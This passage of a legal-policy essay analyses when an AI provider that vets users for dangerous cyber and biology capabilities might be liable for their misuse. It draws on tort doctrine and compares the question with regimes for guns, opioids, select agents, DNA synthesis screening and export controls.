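Negligent entrustment applies to people who supply things. The usual example is lending a car to someone who is plainly drunk. Under the Restatement, a supplier is liable for physical harm if he knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use the thing in an unreasonably dangerous way. Case D fits the rule, but case B doesn't. The rule covers movable objects, though, so a court might not extend it to a model that stays on Calder's own computers. The hospital would then have to rely on ordinary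 negligence.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary negligence should be the main basis for suing AI developers, partly because it covers carelessly entrusting someone with a model that is dangerous but not defective. He imagines a developer that thinks its new model is too dangerous to release but gives a copy to a trusted outside firm for testing. A malicious insider at the firm steals the model and causes harm with it. The developer would have discovered the problem if it had vetted the firm properly. Negligence law would apply, but the special rules on defective products would not, because the developer hasn't sold or commercially distributed the model.

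Ramakrishnan's other examples count against liability. If a developer supplies a model to a university that adapts it badly, and a patient is misdiagnosed, he finds it hard to believe that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had some reason to suspect the university. He also rejects liability for teaching someone to code so well that they become a hacker.

Courts have been wary of making sellers screen their customers. They have ruled, for instance, that car dealers don't have to check whether a buyer has a valid driving licence. Selling cars is an ordinary and accepted business, and judges don't want juries deciding case by case how selective a dealer should have been. If courts saw AI companies in the same way, a provider that checked nobody would not have breached a duty, and the complaint about penalising careful companies would have some merit.

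But courts have asked more of people who hold very dangerous things. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court recognised that a laboratory holding anthrax owed a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. A provider that has judged a capability too dangerous for the public falls somewhere between the car dealer and the laboratory, and is closer to the laboratory when the capability involves biology than when it involves routine security work. The anthrax ruling is also relevant to case C, where Calder might have prevented the theft by requiring stronger logins.

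Ramakrishnan wants judges to keep some room to dismiss misuse claims early, because developers might otherwise withhold capabilities that benefit many people who never pay for them. But he calls the view that developers should owe nothing for misuse indefensible. He does not try to draw the exact boundary.

He also proposes that a claimant who shows a model plainly malfunctioned should be able to reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. One test he suggests is whether the model did something its developer specifically meant it not to do. That test could help the hospital if Calder trained its model to refuse targets outside a user's agreed tests and the model attacked the hospital anyway. It would not help if the tester asked for an exploit without naming a target, since Calder built the model to write exploits for approved testers.

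The kind of harm also matters because negligence law protects people's bodies and property far more readily than their finances. Ramakrishnan notes that it imposes a duty of care to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. A patient whose operation went wrong because the hospital's systems were down would have a stronger claim than a hospital trying to recover the ransom it paid.

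Both would still have to show that Calder's carelessness made the difference. In case A, that means showing that a reasonable check would have exposed the forgery. In case D, Calder could argue that the attacker would have switched to an open model if Calder had closed his account. This argument gets stronger as rival models catch up, but would be weak if he was already halfway through the attack with Calder's help.

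### Duties a company takes on by acting

Calder may owe a duty of care because it supplied something dangerous. Checking could create a further duty if, by starting to protect people, Calder became obliged to do it properly. Section 324A of the Restatement, which the Kansas Court of Appeals quotes in full in *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS*, covers such duties. It applies to someone who undertakes, paid or unpaid, to provide a service to another person that he should recognise as necessary to protect a third. When he does it carelessly and the third person suffers physical harm, he is liable if his carelessness increased the risk, if he had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the third, or if somebody relied on him.

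*Beury v. Hicks* shows that an assurance from tree trimmers can be enough to raise the question of reliance. Mrs Hicks testified that when she told a company's tree trimmers she was worried about a tree, they told her not to worry because they would check it the following summer if it had no leaves. The claim went to the jury on the theory that someone was harmed by relying on the company's undertaking.

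Other courts have required more than good intentions. In the Illinois Supreme Court's *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), parents had told their son that there was to be no alcohol at a party in their home, but guests allegedly drank there anyway. The parents had done nothing to enforce the rule, and the court held that they had not undertaken to protect the guests. In the Kansas case *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream* (2003), customers met a tornado on their way home from a shop. The shop's emergency plan was for its own use and did not amount to a promise to warn or shelter customers. In 2010, the Kansas courts also held that a defendant must have taken on an obligation or meant to serve someone else, not merely have acted.

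Calder would rely on these cases. It checks applicants mainly to protect its own business and satisfy its own policies, as the shop did with its emergency plan. It has never agreed to protect this hospital, and the hospital didn't put off buying better defences because Calder was watching its users. *Bell* is less helpful to Calder in one respect, however. The parents escaped liability partly because they never acted on their words, whereas Calder does read alerts and suspend accounts.

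If a court did find that Calder had undertaken to protect hospitals, whether careless monitoring increased the risk would depend on the baseline. Reading the alerts and ignoring them left the hospital no worse off than if Calder had granted access and never monitored at all. Calder's programme did increase the risk compared with refusing everybody, but it did so by granting access, which ordinary negligence already covers.

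The rule about taking over another's duty may matter more for outside firms that help with checking. If Calder owes the public a careful identity check and pays a company to do it, that company might be directly liable to an injured patient for a careless check. An institution that vouches for its researchers could also be liable, depending on what it had agreed to do.

Checking therefore seems to add only a small duty for Calder itself. Calder's stronger duty comes from supplying a dangerous capability, and it would owe that duty even if it checked nobody.

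### Seals and certificates

Someone who vouches for a person or thing invites others to rely on their word. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a California Court of Appeal case, a woman bought shoes carrying the *Good Housekeeping* magazine seal, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. Hearst, the magazine's publisher, had told readers that it satisfied itself that advertised products were good, and it let manufacturers print the seal on their goods. She claimed that Hearst had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

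The trial court dismissed her claim against Hearst, but the appeal court allowed her to pursue it. Hearst had in effect lent its reputation to help sell the shoes, for its own gain, so it owed buyers ordinary care in issuing the seal. The seal offered only a replacement or a refund, but this did not limit what Hearst might owe for an injury. The judges refused to make Hearst guarantee every pair. It had at most claimed to have examined samples, so they held that it should not have to pay for a manufacturing defect in a single pair.

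A seal therefore committed Hearst to a careful check but not to a good result. By the same reasoning, Calder would have to check carefully that an applicant was a real tester, but would not be guaranteeing his conduct eight months later. Case B differs from a careless version of case A in the same way.

Hearst's potential liability also depended on its having endorsed the shoes. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of a claim against a magazine that had only carried an advertisement. *Hanberry* also does not reach far beyond physical injury. The law firm Severson describes a later buyer who said a certificate had falsely assured her that poultry came from humanely raised chickens. She couldn't use the *Hanberry* rule because nobody had been hurt.

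The litigation over French breast implants is closer to case D. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing firm, had certified PIP's quality system, and PIP needed that certification to sell in the European Union. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued the testing firm, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

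In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the company's records. But a certifier with evidence that a device may not meet the requirements must take all the steps needed to fulfil its role. The court left each country to decide whether patients could claim compensation. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim the same year, though in 2020 it accepted that a certifier could in principle owe patients compensation. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris held TÜV Rheinland negligent.

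The European court's rule fits the four cases well. Under it, Calder would not have to treat every approved tester as a suspect, but it could not ignore the alerts in case D. The analogy is imperfect because European law gave certifiers a role in protecting patients, and no law has given Calder a similar role in protecting hospitals.

A seal can also be judged false without proof of injury. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, the social network, €120 million for breaking three transparency duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). One breach concerned its blue checkmark. Anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully verifying them (SCL, 2025, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). In the Commission's view, this deceived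 users and exposed them to scams such as impersonation.

The act does not require platforms to verify their users, but the Commission objected that X claimed to have verified them without running real checks. A company could avoid this charge by running such checks or by dropping the claim, and neither choice would make it an accomplice of the scammers on its site.

### Saying what a check does not cover

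Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates to websites, has tried to avoid making a promise it can't keep. Browsers use these certificates to confirm that they have reached the right domain and to encrypt the connection. Its director, Aas (2015), explained in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that the certificates show only that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain, not who runs the site or whether it is honest. Many people nevertheless read them as a seal of approval.

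Aas gave several reasons why certificate issuers should not police sites. An issuer has little ongoing knowledge of a site's content, and a site can change much faster than the issuer can replace its certificate. Criminals refused by one issuer can also go to a laxer one, so the protection is only as strong as the weakest check. Let's Encrypt nevertheless checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites at first, because many people were uncomfortable with dropping such checks entirely. It stopped in January 2019.

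Others thought this too relaxed. In the first three months of 2017, the security firm Netcraft blocked phishing attacks, which trick people into revealing passwords, on more than 47,500 sites with valid certificates. It blocked 19,700 of these sites entirely, and 61% of those had certificates from Let's Encrypt. Netcraft argued that issuers should reconsider because misuse on this scale was foreseeable and they could fight it automatically.

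Calder could copy the narrow wording by stating that approval means only that an applicant met certain conditions on a certain date. Hearst's failure to limit its liability suggests that such a statement would not excuse a careless check, but it would make it harder to claim that Calder had promised the applicant would behave well. Calder could not copy the rest of the argument as easily, because Let's Encrypt does not see what happens on a site after it issues a certificate, while Calder's model produces every answer that an approved user receives.

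### Does anyone outside see the approval?

Approval can be a promise only to people who hear about it. According to the published rules of Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes, approval is an account setting that changes how the model responds, and the rules don't provide for a badge or a public register where a tester's clients could look him up. If the hospital had never heard that Calder approved the tester, it can't have relied on the approval, and the comparison with Good Housekeeping fails in all four cases as they stand.

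The answer changes if the tester tells clients that Calder has approved him. Suppose that in case B he shows the hospital a letter from Calder confirming his approval. The hospital hires him and gives him a password, which he later uses in the attack. Calder has now helped him in a second way, by making him look trustworthy. If Calder issued the letter for clients to read, it had a duty to them to be careful about who got one. If the tester forged the letter or advertised his approval without permission, Calder's responsibility would depend on whether it knew and let him continue.

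Some outsiders do learn of approvals. Anthropic has named several large companies in Project Glasswing, and a security firm's customers can find out which models its staff can use. If approval became a selling point, clients might treat it as a professional qualification, although individuals can join OpenAI's lowest tier without proving professional skill. A provider can reduce this risk by forbidding approved users to advertise their status or by publishing what each tier requires.

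A company makes a different promise to the public when it says that it gives a dangerous capability only to vetted defenders. Legislators and neighbours of the hospital may worry less because of that promise. If the vetting is empty, the company has misled them much as X misled its users, which is wrong even if no approved user ever attacks anyone.

### Would liability make providers stop checking?

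If the law held Calder more responsible because it checked, Calder's easiest response might be to stop checking. An early internet case, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), shows how such an incentive can arise. A securities firm sued an online service, Prodigy, over an anonymous message that accused the firm of fraud. Prodigy had published rules on content, used software to screen out offensive words and appointed volunteers who could delete messages. A New York court held that these measures made Prodigy a publisher, responsible like a newspaper for what it carried.

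Four years earlier, a federal court had compared the rival service CompuServe, which did not review messages, to a bookshop, and held that it would be liable only if it knew or had reason to know of a libel. Together, the two rulings made not reviewing messages the safest course for online services.

Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. One part bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Another protects a service that restricts objectionable material in good faith. A service could now delete some messages without becoming responsible for those it missed.

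If a court blamed Calder in case B for having checked the tester, it would repeat the mistake in *Stratton Oakmont*. In case D, Calder would be held responsible for what it did after it found something, but even that creates some reason not to look. Ramakrishnan points out that a company that investigates its products' risks also gives claimants evidence that it knew about them, which can expose it to punitive damages (extra damages meant as punishment).

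He also gives an example that applies directly to verified access. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can log what users do, and the logs may prove that the model helped with an attack. If the developer publishes the model for download instead, victims will often struggle to show which model the attacker used, so the riskier release is harder to sue over. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was, does nothing to offset this. Negligence law partly does, because a jury can blame the developer for choosing the riskier release without a good reason.

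The objection also assumes that a company can avoid liability by not checking, which is less likely as checking becomes normal. *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025) cites a RAND report for the point that AI developers may be liable, especially if they fall short of the industry's best practices. OpenAI and Anthropic both verify users now, so a third company that sold the same capability to anyone would have to explain why it didn't check.

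Liability alone is not enough either. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose between three sets of precautions. Because it can't pay out more than it has, its own expected loss is only a small part of the total expected loss.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss to everyone | Expected loss to the company if it is liable |
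|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the company pays for its precautions and bears the expected loss. The total is $60 million with basic precautions, $75 million with advanced ones and $205 million with comprehensive ones, so it chooses the basic ones. Now suppose a court would find the company negligent only if it used less than the advanced precautions. The company would then choose the advanced ones, because they would cost it $50 million with no liability, while the basic ones would still cost it $60 million.

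Ramakrishnan says that negligence liability also encourages the comprehensive precautions, but on these figures the encouragement is too weak. Compared with the basic precautions, they would cost the company $190 million more and reduce its liability by at most $50 million, although society as a whole would be far better off. He concludes that governments also need to require precautions in advance.

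### Rewarding providers that check

One way to answer the incentive objection is to give careful providers a legal safe harbour. Section 230 may not protect them. When the U.S. Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that an AI that writes poetry or polemics produces content of its own, which the section would not protect, but the Court did not decide the point.

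In October 2025, Hopkins and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed a certification scheme for AI companies that covers biological risks. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write standards for testing models for dangerous biological abilities and for reducing the risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would accredit independent evaluators, who would certify the companies that met the standards. Courts would probably accept a certificate as strong evidence of good practice, which would in effect shield the company from many claims. Smaller developers would especially benefit, because they can't afford the tests that the largest companies run and may look careless by comparison.

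A California bill, SB 813, would have protected developers more explicitly. If a developer held a private body's certification when an injury occurred, courts would have presumed it had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Hopkins and colleagues object that developers would shop around for the laxest certifier, the same weakness Aas saw in website certificates. Government accreditation against a single standard is meant to prevent this, but it might not be enough, since TÜV Rheinland was an officially designated certifier when it missed PIP's fraud.

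A safe harbour can protect providers that don't properly check users if it requires them to have a procedure but not to follow it. A similar problem arose with Section 230, which Congress passed partly to encourage moderation. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that it protects services even if they fail to remove harmful content after being told about it.

A better safe harbour for verified access would protect the provider from the particular unfairness in *Stratton Oakmont*. Courts could not treat the mere fact that it checked, kept records or suspended some users as a reason to hold it liable for the ones it missed. The provider would still have to show that it carried out its checks, and it would lose the protection for any account it had good reason to suspect. The safe harbour would cover Calder in case B, and in case A if its check was reasonable, but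 not in case D.

Legislators in 2026 have mostly been adding duties instead. Ramakrishnan mentions a proposed federal law, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would require developers to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. A Florida bill would let children and their guardians sue operators of companion chatbots for up to $10,000 per violation. Both bills mainly address harm to people who use AI, so neither would do much to help a hospital that a user attacks.

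Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that wrongfully injures somebody should owe extra damages if it did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or did not hire independent investigators. Under the proposal, directors could also be personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. One company's use of hardware security keys could then become the standard for its competitors.

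Both approaches work only if someone can find out what the provider did. If SB 813 had been law in case D and Calder had been certified, it would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care during the weeks when its staff were ignoring the alerts. The hospital could have overturned that presumption only with Calder's own records.

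## What licensing and certification elsewhere show

Gun dealers, pharmacists, pathogen laboratories, DNA manufacturers and exporters decided whom to supply with dangerous things long before AI companies did. Their regimes differ in who sets the eligibility conditions, who checks that a person meets them, what the check covers, and what the checker owes when an approved person does harm. What the checker owes depends heavily on the other three, so comparing these regimes with Calder only by who ended up paying can mislead.

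### Gun sales in the United States

Congress has barred some groups from having guns, including people convicted of felonies or domestic violence and people whom a court has committed to a mental institution. A licensed dealer looks at the buyer's photo ID, has him fill in a form, and sends his details to the FBI's background check system or to a state agency that runs the check. Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* counts 25.05 million checks that year, down from a record 39.3 million in 2020. The check compares the buyer with government records, so it doesn't show what he plans to do with the gun. Federal law doesn't require private sellers who aren't in the gun business to run a check, though some states do.

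A gun dealer relies on records that other people keep, and the federal government has paid settlements when those records were late or missing. In 2015 Dylann Roof killed nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. A drug arrest should have stopped him from buying his pistol, but the FBI did not find the police report within three business days, after which a dealer may complete the sale without an answer. The government settled with the survivors and families for $88 million. In 2017 a former airman killed 26 people, including an unborn child, at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. The Air Force had never told the FBI that he had been convicted of assaulting his wife and stepson. A judge held the government 60% responsible, and it later settled for $144.5 million.

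The shop that sold the Texas gunman his rifle had run the check and received permission to go ahead. The Texas Supreme Court ended the families' case against the shop in 2021 under the same 2005 statute that defeated Mexico's suit against the gun manufacturers. The statute has a separate exception from the one Mexico tried to use, which lets victims sue for negligent entrustment if the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer was likely to use the gun dangerously.

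A Missouri case shows how the entrustment exception works. In 2012 Janet Delana telephoned a gun shop and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her daughter, who was seriously mentally ill. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a gun after a background check raised no bar to the sale, and she killed her father the same day. In 2016 the Missouri Supreme Court held that the federal statute blocked an ordinary negligence claim but allowed one for negligent entrustment, and the shop's insurers and owners settled for $2.2 million. The case closely resembles case D, in which Calder had properly approved the user and then received a specific warning about him.

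A background check can't catch a straw purchase, in which someone with a clean record buys a gun for somebody else, because the person at the counter is eligible. The purchaser must also state on a form that he is the actual buyer, so a straw purchaser has to lie in writing, which is a federal crime. In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a former police officer who had bought a pistol for his uncle, even though the uncle could lawfully have bought it himself. In 2022 Congress made straw purchasing a crime in its own right.

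A dealer who ignores signs that a buyer is acting for someone else can be liable too. In 2015 a Milwaukee jury ordered Badger Guns to pay nearly $6 million to two police officers. An 18-year-old had shot them with a pistol that an older man bought for him while both were in the shop. In verified access, the equivalent of that buyer is an approved tester who runs exploits for a friend. Calder could not tell from the tester's papers that he would do this, but it might notice if his requests began to involve someone else's targets.

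### Do gun checks reduce deaths?

The research organisation RAND has produced the most thorough review of the evidence, spending ten years grading studies of 18 types of gun law. The fifth edition, RAND (2026), draws on 207 studies. We Are The Mighty, a military news site, reports that the review found moderate evidence that dealers' background checks reduce firearm homicides, and that extending checks to private sales reduces homicides overall. Moderate is the second-highest of RAND's grades for evidence of an effect, which rate how strong the evidence is, not how many lives a law saves. RAND had already given that grade to checks on private sales in *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023).

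Some states go further and require a permit to purchase, which a buyer must get from the police or another authority before going to a shop. RAND grades the evidence that these laws reduce homicides as limited, one grade below moderate, although it is more confident of it than before. Studies of individual states have found large effects. In 2020 Alexander McCourt and colleagues compared four states from 1985 to 2017. They estimated that Connecticut's permit law cut firearm homicides by about 28% and that Missouri's repeal of its law raised them by about 47%. Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had extended checks to private handgun sales without requiring a permit, showed no comparable fall. Four states are too few to rule out other causes, such as changes in policing or the drug trade.

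*Improving Gun Policy Science* reports that RAND's review consistently found inadequate evidence on the effects of gun policies. RAND attributes this to the difficulty of the research and decades of low federal funding, and points out that a lack of evidence doesn't show that a law has no effect.

The gun evidence gives verified access some support. Checking only a buyer's past seems to prevent some killings, even in a country with many guns where a determined buyer can find a private seller. But researchers needed hundreds of studies, and homicide counts from every state, to reach even moderate confidence. AI companies have far fewer verified users, and the public can't see how many of them misuse their access, so evidence of this quality about verified access is unlikely soon.

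### Prescriptions and the second checker

American law divides responsibility for prescription drugs among several parties. State boards license doctors, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers those who prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids. The doctor decides whether a patient needs the drug and, under federal regulations, is mainly responsible for prescribing it properly. The pharmacist has a "corresponding responsibility" and breaks the law by knowingly filling a prescription that has no legitimate medical purpose.

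A genuine prescription from a licensed doctor therefore doesn't settle whether a pharmacist should fill it. The DEA expects pharmacists to notice warning signs, such as patients who drive hundreds of miles, pay cash, or arrive in groups with identical prescriptions, and to resolve their doubts before handing over the drug. In April 2025 the pharmacy chain Walgreens agreed to pay up to $350 million to settle federal allegations that it had filled millions of unlawful prescriptions. Prosecutors said its pharmacists were under pressure to work quickly and that managers had ignored evidence of the problem.

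An institution that vouches for a researcher is like a doctor who signs a prescription, and the AI provider is like the pharmacist who fills it. The pharmacist may rely on the doctor's medical judgment, but not if she has reason to think the doctor is selling prescriptions.

Drug wholesalers are further from the patient than doctors and pharmacists, but they see patterns that neither of them sees. Since 1971 they have had to run a system for detecting suspicious orders, meaning orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern, and to report them to the DEA. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the DEA's decision to strip Masters Pharmaceutical of its registration. The court accepted that a wholesaler that finds an order suspicious must either refuse to ship it or investigate until it has dispelled the suspicion. Under that rule, Calder could not have left the account in case D open while its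 staff had yet to review the alerts.

The three largest drug wholesalers agreed in 2021 to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to settle claims that they had contributed to the opioid epidemic, without admitting wrongdoing. They had pointed out, correctly, that each wholesaler knew only its own shipments to a pharmacy, while the DEA had everyone's figures. A 2018 law required the DEA to tell wholesalers how much their customers were buying elsewhere. No agency does this for AI providers. Someone planning a cyberattack could get the reconnaissance from one company and the exploit from another, and neither would see enough to be alarmed.

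The effect of tighter controls on opioids is disputed, because users had other sources. After Florida closed its "pill mills", clinics that sold prescriptions to almost anyone, the rate of deaths involving oxycodone fell by about half between 2010 and 2012. Nationally, though, opioid prescriptions fell from about 255 million in 2012 to 143 million in 2020, while yearly deaths from opioid overdoses rose from about 23,000 to 69,000, mainly because of illegally made fentanyl. The controls may still have kept many people from becoming addicted. But people already addicted could switch to a supplier that checked nothing, much as a misuser refused by Calder could switch to an open-weight model.

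*Ruan v. United States* (2022) concerned two doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, who had been convicted of unlawfully distributing opioids and sentenced to more than 20 years each. Both said they had believed they were practising medicine. The Supreme Court ruled that once a doctor shows he was authorised to prescribe, prosecutors must prove he knew he was going beyond his authority, or intended to. The more unreasonable the belief a doctor claims, the more readily a jury may conclude that he never held it.

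Approved testers are in a similar position to doctors. The tester in case B knows that the hospital never agreed, whereas a tester who misreads a contract and scans the wrong server has made a mistake. *Ruan* interprets one drug statute and doesn't govern hacking cases, but it is a useful reminder to a provider's staff that activity outside the agreed scope isn't yet evidence of a crime. Asking the user is a good way to find out what he believed.

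### Dangerous pathogens and the trusted insider

The US government keeps a list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins it considers most dangerous to public health or agriculture. Laboratories must register before holding them. The FBI checks each person who will have access for legal bars, such as a felony record, and repeats the check at least every three years. Most of these rules were made after the anthrax letters of 2001. *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the letters infected 22 people, killed five and put 32,000 on preventive antibiotics.

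The FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for years at the US Army's Fort Detrick laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, so some doubt remains.

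If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, no identity check or test of competence could have stopped him. He was who he said he was, his employer had a good reason to give him anthrax, and he was one of the country's leading experts on it. A check of his medical history might have worked. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists reported in 2011 that this history should have disqualified him from holding a clearance. He had signed forms allowing the Army to see his records, but the Army did not follow up. The widow of Robert Stevens, the first person to die, sued, and in her case the Florida Supreme Court recognised that a laboratory has a duty to guard its anthrax. The government settled the lawsuit for $2.5 million.

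Rules the government issued in 2012 also require laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents to assess whether a person is suitable before granting access, keep assessing them afterwards, and give colleagues a way to report worrying behaviour. An AI provider can't do this for its customers' staff, because it never meets them. It can at most require the employer to do it, as OpenAI's biology terms do by requiring controls against insider threats.

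Investigators can also suspect the wrong person. Before settling on Ivins, the FBI spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who lost his job and was never charged. He later received a settlement worth about $5.8 million. A provider that monitors approved users will sometimes wrongly suspect an honest customer too, though with less harm, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes anything about compensating such customers.

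### Customer checks on synthetic DNA

Firms that make DNA to order are a closer comparison with AI providers. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* points out that an order shows both what the customer wants and who the customer is. The seller can check the sequence against those of known pathogens and also check the buyer. Calder similarly sees both a request and the account it comes from.

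DNA manufacturers worried early on that filling an ordinary order might make them unwitting accomplices to a serious felony. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace this fear to a 2004 law that made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, punishable by at least 25 years in prison. The law also covered any virus that shared more than 85% of smallpox's gene sequence, arguably including the virus used as the smallpox vaccine. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter added to the manufacturers' discomfort by ordering a short, harmless fragment of the smallpox genome, using an invented company name and the address of a London house.

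Leading manufacturers then formed consortia and wrote their own rules, partly to prevent badly designed laws. Members of the main one, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, agreed to supply sequences from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research, and not to sell them to resellers that don't identify the end users. In voluntary guidance, the US government asked sellers to look for red flags such as an unclear identity, an unusual method of payment, or a proposed use that doesn't fit the buyer's job.

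Esvelt (2024), in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, told a US Senate committee about a test of how well this worked. In 2023 or early 2024, with the FBI's approval, his team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered from 38 firms DNA encoding fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. The person placing the orders used a false name, had no background in influenza and pretended to work for an organisation that does no laboratory work. Thirty-six of the firms shipped DNA, together sending enough to make the virus three times over. None of this was illegal. The complete virus is a select agent, but anyone could lawfully buy it in pieces.

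According to Epstein and colleagues, the industry consortium called the study misleading because the sellers knew that the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and said that its members had screened correctly. Twelve of the companies were members, so at least ten members must have shipped. The MIT connection explains why a seller might have relaxed, but it isn't much comfort, because an impostor would also use a famous institution's name.

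The test also doesn't show which check failed. The researchers had disguised the orders so that they didn't exactly match sequences from any regulated pathogen. Some firms may have missed the fragments and so had no reason to look hard at the buyer. Others may have spotted them and trusted the customer. The difference matters to Calder because a company that misses a dangerous request needs better detectors, while one that notices it but trusts the account needs a better check on people. Detectors also need constant updating. In October 2025, scientists from Microsoft and several DNA companies reported that AI-redesigned proteins could get past some screening tools. After they wrote a software patch, the tools flagged all but 3% of the malicious orders.

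Until recently, American rules relied on sellers' word that they screened orders. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from firms that attested to screening, but President Trump rescinded it in May 2025. The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test the suppliers.

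The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks it can lose federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The penalties apply to improper purchases whether or not anyone is harmed. Like the rules for banks, the policy punishes a failure to check without treating it as help with an attack.

The federal screening requirement doesn't cover buyers without federal money. A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and Gammack complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a firm that skips the checks may win the order. He is an industry executive who would gain from rules that bind his cheaper rivals, but his point about incentives is sound. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the checks to everyone who sells in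 the United States.

Other countries are moving in the same direction. Britain issued guidance in 2024 that has sellers ask customers to update their details every 18 months, and the proposed EU Biotech Act would make screening compulsory. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggest that American rules could spread abroad because foreign firms want to sell in the United States. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify.

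### Exports and promises about end use

Governments decide which goods need an export licence and who may receive them, but the exporter deals with the buyer. Exporters of weapons and other sensitive equipment often have to obtain an end-user certificate, in which the recipient states what the goods are for and promises not to pass them on without permission. The certificate is much like the promise that Calder's testers sign. The exporter can rely on it, and the authorities have grounds to act against a recipient who breaks it, but it doesn't control where the goods go.

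Under the US Commerce Department's "know your customer" guidance, an exporter generally doesn't have to check such statements if nothing looks wrong. If there are red flags, it has to inquire, and if the answers don't resolve them, it should hold the shipment or consult the department. Typical red flags are a small bakery that orders advanced computers, a buyer who declines the installation and training that normally come with a machine, and a freight company named as the final destination. Under the guidance, a firm also can't protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask about end use.

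This is a better model for case A than the gun dealer's instant check because it tells a seller when it may stop asking questions and when it must continue. A tester with a plausible employer, a matching work history and requests that suit his job raises no flag. An applicant who claims ten years' experience but can't explain the terms of a routine test does raise one, as a bakery ordering a supercomputer would.

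Whether an exporter goes to prison can depend on what he knew about how his goods would be used. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Saddam Hussein's Iraq large quantities of thiodiglycol, a chemical used both in textile dyeing and in making mustard gas. A Dutch court found that he knew it was for mustard gas, and in 2005 it sentenced him to 15 years for complicity in war crimes, which an appeal court raised to 17. The court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of an intent to destroy the Kurds as a people.

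States can also be assistors. Under Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the aiding state committed it. The commission's commentary adds that the aid must be given with a view to facilitating the wrong, so lawyers disagree about whether knowledge is enough or the state must also share the purpose. Philosophers and criminal courts disagree about Calder in the same way.

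The International Court of Justice applied related principles in its 2007 ruling on Bosnia's case against Serbia over the massacre at Srebrenica. Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb forces money and weapons for years. The court held that this did not make Serbia complicit in the genocide, because nobody had proved that its leaders knew, when they supplied the aid, that a genocide was about to happen or under way. But it found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide, which requires a state to use whatever influence it has as soon as it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk.

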